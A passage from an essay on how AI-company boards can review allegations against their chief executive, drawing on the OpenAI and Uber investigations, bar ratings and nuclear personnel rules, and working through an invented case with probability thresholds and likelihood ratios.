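The lack of a written report did more damage. People involved told Farrow and Marantz that the lawyers had briefed Summers and Taylor orally, partly on the advice of the two men's personal lawyers. Taylor said the briefings left "no need for a formal written report". Companies sometimes avoid written findings because opponents in a lawsuit can demand them. But without a report, OpenAI's directors can't settle even simple disputes about the review. Altman said he believed every director who joined after his return had received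 the briefing, and a person with direct knowledge called that a lie. Any director could check this if there were a written report and a list of who had received it.

### What Uber published

In February 2017 Susan Fowler, a former engineer at Uber, published a blog post alleging harassment and retaliation at the company. Uber hired the law firm Covington & Burling the next day, and on 1 March its board set up a special committee to oversee the work. Gizmodo reports that the lawyers interviewed more than 200 current and former employees, held anonymous online focus groups and searched company databases. In June Uber published 13 pages of recommendations.

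The lawyers' first recommendation was to review and reallocate the responsibilities of Travis Kalanick, the chief executive. They also recommended a chief operating officer to act as his full partner, a more independent board, an oversight committee, and pay for senior leaders that depended partly on how they responded to complaints, according to eWeek. But Transport Topics' *Uber CEO to Take Leave, Diminished Role After Workplace Scandals* points out that the public document did not address Fowler's individual claims.

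OpenAI published conclusions about what had happened but no criticism specific enough to check. Uber published few facts to justify its remedies, but it described the remedies in detail. This was more useful to outsiders, who could at least see whether the company hired the recommended operating officer.

Uber also separated two jobs that boards often combine. Covington looked at leadership and culture, while a second firm, Perkins Coie, examined more than 200 individual complaints. Perkins Coie's inquiry led to more than 20 dismissals, according to Business Insider's *Here's the 13-page report that's shaking up Uber's culture*. According to TechYes, another 31 employees went to training or counselling, seven received written warnings, 100 complaints led to no action and 57 were still open. More than a third of the closed complaints had consequences. A board judging an AI leader could have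 one reviewer decide specific claims and another recommend changes to how the company is run.

The review had limited power over Kalanick because he and close allies held voting control of Uber (Fortune, 2017). The lawyers did not call for him to step aside. He announced a leave of absence when the recommendations came out and resigned a week later under pressure from investors.

### Judges and nuclear weapons

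Both companies started asking questions after a public crisis, when everyone already had a side. Two American systems collect colleagues' views routinely.

The American Bar Association, a lawyers' organisation, has rated candidates for federal judgeships since the 1950s. A committee member confidentially interviews judges and lawyers who know the candidate's work, often several dozen, and asks about integrity, competence and temperament. The interviewer then puts any criticisms to the candidate. If the interviewer can't disclose a criticism without exposing its source, the committee must ignore it. When a candidate seems likely to be rated "not qualified", a second member repeats the evaluation.

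An AI company could easily copy the second evaluation. The rule about undisclosed criticism is fair, but a company would lose more testimony under it than the bar does. A judge may have worked with hundreds of lawyers, so criticism rarely reveals who made it. In a small executive team it often does, and reviewers would have to discard any account whose source refused to be identified. A board could adapt the rule by using such an account to decide which records to request, but not as evidence for a finding.

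The ratings also show how confidential interviews can go wrong. In 2019 the committee rated Lawrence VanDyke "not qualified" after 60 interviews, reporting that people had called him arrogant and lazy. He could not rebut such general criticisms from unnamed colleagues, and the lead evaluator had once donated to his opponent in an election. The Senate confirmed him. Researchers have found that Democratic presidents' nominees to the appeals courts got better ratings than similar nominees of Republican presidents, and that ratings did not predict how often higher courts reversed a judge. In 2025 the Justice Department stopped helping the association vet nominees. A chief executive could also refuse to cooperate unless the employment contract required it.

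The Personnel Reliability Program covers members of the US armed forces who work with nuclear weapons. A commander or other official reviews each person's medical and personnel records before certifying them. Colleagues and supervisors must then report signs of unreliability, such as heavy drinking or erratic behaviour, and those certified must report their own problems. The official can immediately suspend someone from nuclear duties without finding that they did anything wrong, and can reinstate them later. A separate rule requires two people to be present for critical tasks.

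AI companies could borrow the duty to report, the suspension without blame and the two-person rule. Suspension would be harder to use on a chief executive, because investors and staff would treat even a week's absence as a verdict. The programme also screens for people who are unfit or careless, but a skilled deceiver might seem reliable. Most importantly, it relies on a superior who can remove the person under review, and it does not cover the president, who alone can order a nuclear strike.

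A duty to report doesn't guarantee that people will report, either. In 2014 the Air Force found that about 90 officers at a missile base in Montana had cheated on tests or known about the cheating and kept quiet. Exposure would have hurt their friends and their own careers, and an executive team has much the same reason to protect its chief.

### A review in nine steps

1. **Write the mandate.** The board should list the claims from its claim sheet and the period to cover, and let the reviewer add to both. It should ask about honesty as well as crime. A mandate is too narrow if witnesses keep trying to describe relevant events and interviewers keep turning them back to one weekend.

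2. **Choose independent reviewers.** Directors whom the leader did not recruit should sign the contract. This could be hard at OpenAI, where only two of the Foundation's 11 directors do not also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a page by critics of the company. In their proposals for outside reviews of AI companies, Homewood and colleagues rate law firms highly for gathering evidence but low for AI expertise, and suggest that firms with different strengths could work together. They warn that reviewers may go easy on a client they want to keep, so the board should bar the firm from other work for the company for a few years. Large later contracts would be a sign that this step had failed.

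3. **Sample witnesses by role.** The reviewer can choose them as a board chooses referees, and use the same interview form. If the company supplies the list instead, the person who prepares the board's papers may never get a call. The reviewer should record how many people in each role accepted, refused or never answered.

4. **Protect witnesses from reprisal.** The release from confidentiality and a board veto over dismissing witnesses should be in place before the first interview. Homewood and colleagues note that some employees stay quiet because they expect nothing to change, so the reviewer should tell them what the board can do with the findings. Fear may show in many refusals, or in current staff giving much kinder answers than former staff. Former staff may also be bitter, so the gap is only a reason to look further.

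5. **Secure the documents.** This should happen before the leader knows which claims are under review. Organisation charts and board minutes show how a company is supposed to work, but Homewood and colleagues warn that they give little assurance about what staff actually do. For a claim about a safety panel, the reviewer needs the approval emails, the messages around them and the system logs. A total such as 30,000 documents can't show whether the right ones were included. Missing weeks, or a search that left out the leader's phone, would be a bad sign.

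6. **Get the leader's reply.** The leader should receive each claim in writing, with its date and the evidence for it, and have perhaps two weeks to answer and suggest witnesses. The 2023 board skipped this step. Securing the documents first removes much of the danger that Sutskever saw in warning Altman. The step has become a formality if the draft findings are older than the reply and nobody has revised them.

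7. **Grade the findings.** The reviewer should mark each claim as established, probable, unresolved, improbable or refuted, with a separate grade for whether the leader knew the truth. Homewood and colleagues observe that reviewers seldom grade their confidence and more often use a pass or fail. A board weighing doubtful testimony needs the confidence. "Breakdown in trust" is an example of failure, because it covers every claim without deciding any.

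8. **Keep a written record.** Every director should read the full report, including those who join later. Lawyers can help protect it from disclosure in lawsuits. If directors remember different conclusions a year later, the board has failed at this step.

9. **Publish a summary.** The reviewer should write it, because outsiders may suspect a company of leaving out the worst findings. It should give the mandate, the methods, the graded findings and the changes that the company will make. A reader who can't tell which claims the reviewer examined has received a press release.

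Much of this work can be done before anyone makes an accusation. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that outside directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. An internal audit team works inside the company but reports to the board, and tells directors how far to trust what they hear from executives. It could also run the quarterly spot checks on safety assurances and receive complaints from staff. None of the frontier companies seemed to have such a team when Schuett wrote. He doesn't claim that one would have prevented the crisis at OpenAI, and he warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors. An annual outside review would help reveal such influence, and the fixed schedule would stop a company from choosing a flattering time for the review.

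### How sure a board has to be

Musk's lawsuit ended without a finding on whether Altman was honest, and other boards can't count on a court to decide such questions for them. Directors have to act on a probability, and how high it must be depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do.

Let *p* be the probability that the leader is untrustworthy, C1 the cost of acting against a trustworthy leader, and C2 the cost of failing to act against an untrustworthy one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C1, and not acting has an expected cost of *p* × C2. Acting is therefore better when:

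*p* > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If wrongly keeping the leader would be four times as bad as wrongly dismissing them, the threshold for dismissal is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If the two mistakes would be equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is roughly the standard in American civil cases. Under the old maxim that it is better to let ten guilty people escape than to punish one innocent person, it is 10/11, or 91%.

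C2 should include only the harm that dismissal would prevent. Dismissal prevents much less if the successor would probably take the same risks, or if the leader would take most of the staff to a competitor. People who fear catastrophe from AI may overlook this and set the threshold too close to zero. C1 is also larger than a lost salary, and at OpenAI in 2023 it included the risk of losing nearly the whole workforce.

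A 20% threshold has two serious problems, even if the board has weighed the harm of each kind of mistake correctly. First, if boards dismissed leaders who each had exactly a 20% chance of being untrustworthy, four out of five of those dismissed would be trustworthy. Second, other people will read a dismissal as a finding of guilt, whatever the board announces. Criminal courts demand far more certainty because a conviction declares someone guilty, whereas a chief executive has no right to keep the job. A board that dismisses someone over a 30% chance of untrustworthiness should therefore honour the contract, avoid calling the person dishonest and say that it could not get enough assurance.

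A low threshold for dismissal also rewards false accusations. Suppose a board starts with a 10% suspicion that a leader committed misconduct, and colleagues report misconduct in 30% of cases where it happened and 10% where it didn't. One report then raises the suspicion to 25%, which this board considers enough for dismissal. Once rivals notice, they will invent more reports. If the reporting rates rise to 35% and 25%, one report raises the suspicion to only about 13%. Because the board acted so readily on single accusations, even a true one is now very weak evidence. Requiring a document or a second independent source before dismissal would limit this damage, though it would also leave some true complaints without a remedy.

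### Measures short of dismissal

Both problems shrink when the board has options besides dismissing the leader or doing nothing. It can require the panel's decision to accompany every safety assurance. It can split the leader's powers, for example by letting only the board appoint, pay or dismiss the head of safety. It can also require both the head of safety and the chief executive to sign off on a model before the company releases it.

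The table gives invented values for harm, in arbitrary units. The value for wrongly doing nothing is still four times the value for wrongly dismissing the leader.

| Measure | Cost if the leader is trustworthy | Cost if not | Best choice when the probability is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 40 | Below 3% |
| Documents with every safety assurance | 0.5 | 25 | 3–9% |
| Second signature | 2 | 10 | 9–44% |
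| Dismissal | 10 | 0 | Above 44% |

Compared with requiring a second signature, dismissal does 8 units more harm if the leader is trustworthy and 10 units less if not. Dismissal is therefore the better choice only when the probability that the leader is untrustworthy exceeds 8 / (8 + 10), or 44%. When the only alternative was inaction, the threshold was 20%. Intermediate measures let the board protect itself at low probabilities and reserve dismissal for cases with much stronger evidence. They also give rivals less reason to invent complaints, since a successful complaint would only add paperwork.

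All this depends on the measures working. Carroll Wainwright, a former OpenAI researcher, told Farrow and Marantz that Altman "sets up structures that, on paper, constrain him in the future" and then removes them when they begin to constrain him. If a leader could evade both the documents and the second signature, so that each measure left 35 of the 40 units of harm, the threshold for dismissal would fall back to about 21%. A board should make sure that the leader can't choose the second signatory or change the rule. If the signatory approves everything for a year, the board should recheck a few of those approvals, because they could mean either that every release was sound or that the signatory isn't reading the files.

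The fairest time to adopt these measures is before anyone complains, when they don't imply suspicion. If the leader controls the votes, as Zuckerberg does at Meta, the board can't impose them. Investors or regulators would have to make them a condition of something the leader wants.

### An invented case from claim sheet to decision

At an invented company called Ostrel, the chief executive tells the board on 3 March that the safety panel has approved a release. In May, the head of testing complains that the panel did not meet until 10 March and that the chief executive knew this. The claim sheet lists a 1 March email that gave the meeting date.

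The board wants to know whether the chief executive knowingly gives it false safety assurances, and initially puts the probability at 10%. The directors secure the mailboxes and hire a law firm and an AI evaluator. The reviewers check all 20 safety assurances that the board received in the past year and interview ten people chosen by role.

The panel's records show that the statement was false, and the server log shows that the chief executive had opened the email. The reviewers think they would find evidence like this in 40% of cases where a leader deceives the board and in 8% of cases where a busy but honest leader forgets, which gives a likelihood ratio of 5.

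Of the other 19 assurances, 17 were right. The two wrong ones also made a release look safer than it was. Nearly all of a deceiver's errors would do this, but so would most of an honest optimist's, so the direction of these two errors has a likelihood ratio of only 1.4.

Four of the ten witnesses say the chief executive told staff one thing and the board another. The reviewers trace the sources and find that two witnesses saw this themselves and the other two heard it from the first two. Both first-hand witnesses had recently lost a dispute over budgets, so the reviewers give each a ratio of 2. Five other witnesses describe years of honest dealing, and the reviewers give each a ratio of 0.8. The last witness knows nothing relevant.

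The chief executive replies with a briefing note from the chief of staff, dated 2 March, that wrongly lists the panel's approval as complete. An honest leader would be more likely to have such a note, but somebody could have written it later. The reviewers give it a ratio of 0.5.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | – | 10% |
| False assurance despite the opened email | 5 | 36% |
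| Two other errors that favoured release | 1.4 | 44% |
| Two first-hand critics | 2 × 2 = 4 | 76% |
| Five favourable witnesses | 0.8⁵ = 0.33 | 50% |
| The briefing note | 0.5 | 34% |

Given the costs in the earlier table, a second signature is warranted at 34%. The board then changes one assumption at a time to see whether the conclusion changes.

| Change | Probability | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
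| Start at 5% | 19% | Second signature |
| Start at 20% | 53% | Dismissal |
| Email evidence has a ratio of 3 | 23% | Second signature |
| Email evidence has a ratio of 10 | 50% | Dismissal |
| First-hand critics have ratios of 1.5 | 22% | Second signature |
| First-hand critics have ratios of 3 | 53% | Dismissal |
| All four critics count as independent | 67% | Dismissal |

Each change supports requiring at least a second signature, so the board can impose that straight away. Dismissal depends on numbers that reasonable directors could dispute, and arguing about whether a witness deserves a 2 or a 3 won't help much. Checking the briefing note would help more, because the file's history can show when the chief of staff wrote it. If it dates from after the complaint, somebody has fabricated evidence. The ratio would then change from 0.5 to perhaps 4, and the probability would rise to 80%.

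The server shows that the chief of staff wrote the note on 2 March and that the chief executive opened it an hour before the board meeting. The reviewers lower the note's ratio to 0.25, and the probability falls to 20%. A board that could only dismiss the chief executive or do nothing would now be right at its threshold, where a tiny change in the estimate could decide a career and perhaps the future of a company. Ostrel's board has other options, so its decision is much easier. Starting at 20% instead of 10%, or giving the critics ratios of 3, would raise the probability to only 36%. Making both changes would raise it to 56% and favour dismissal.

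The estimates of harm matter less. Even if dismissing a trustworthy leader did half as much harm as the board assumed, the threshold between requiring a second signature and dismissing the leader would be 23%, which is uncomfortably close to 20% but still above it.

The board records that the assurance of 3 March was false, but that it has not established that the chief executive knew this. It keeps the chief executive in post, requires the head of safety's signature on releases for two years, and asks to see the panel's decision with every safety assurance. It gives all the directors the full report and publishes the reviewers' summary.

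The board also decides in advance what evidence would change its mind. Another false assurance that contradicted a document the chief executive had opened, again with a likelihood ratio of 5, would raise the probability from 20% to 56%. The board would then dismiss the chief executive unless the reply explained the discrepancy. An honest but forgetful leader could make the same mistake, and the second signature gives someone a chance to catch it before it reaches the board.
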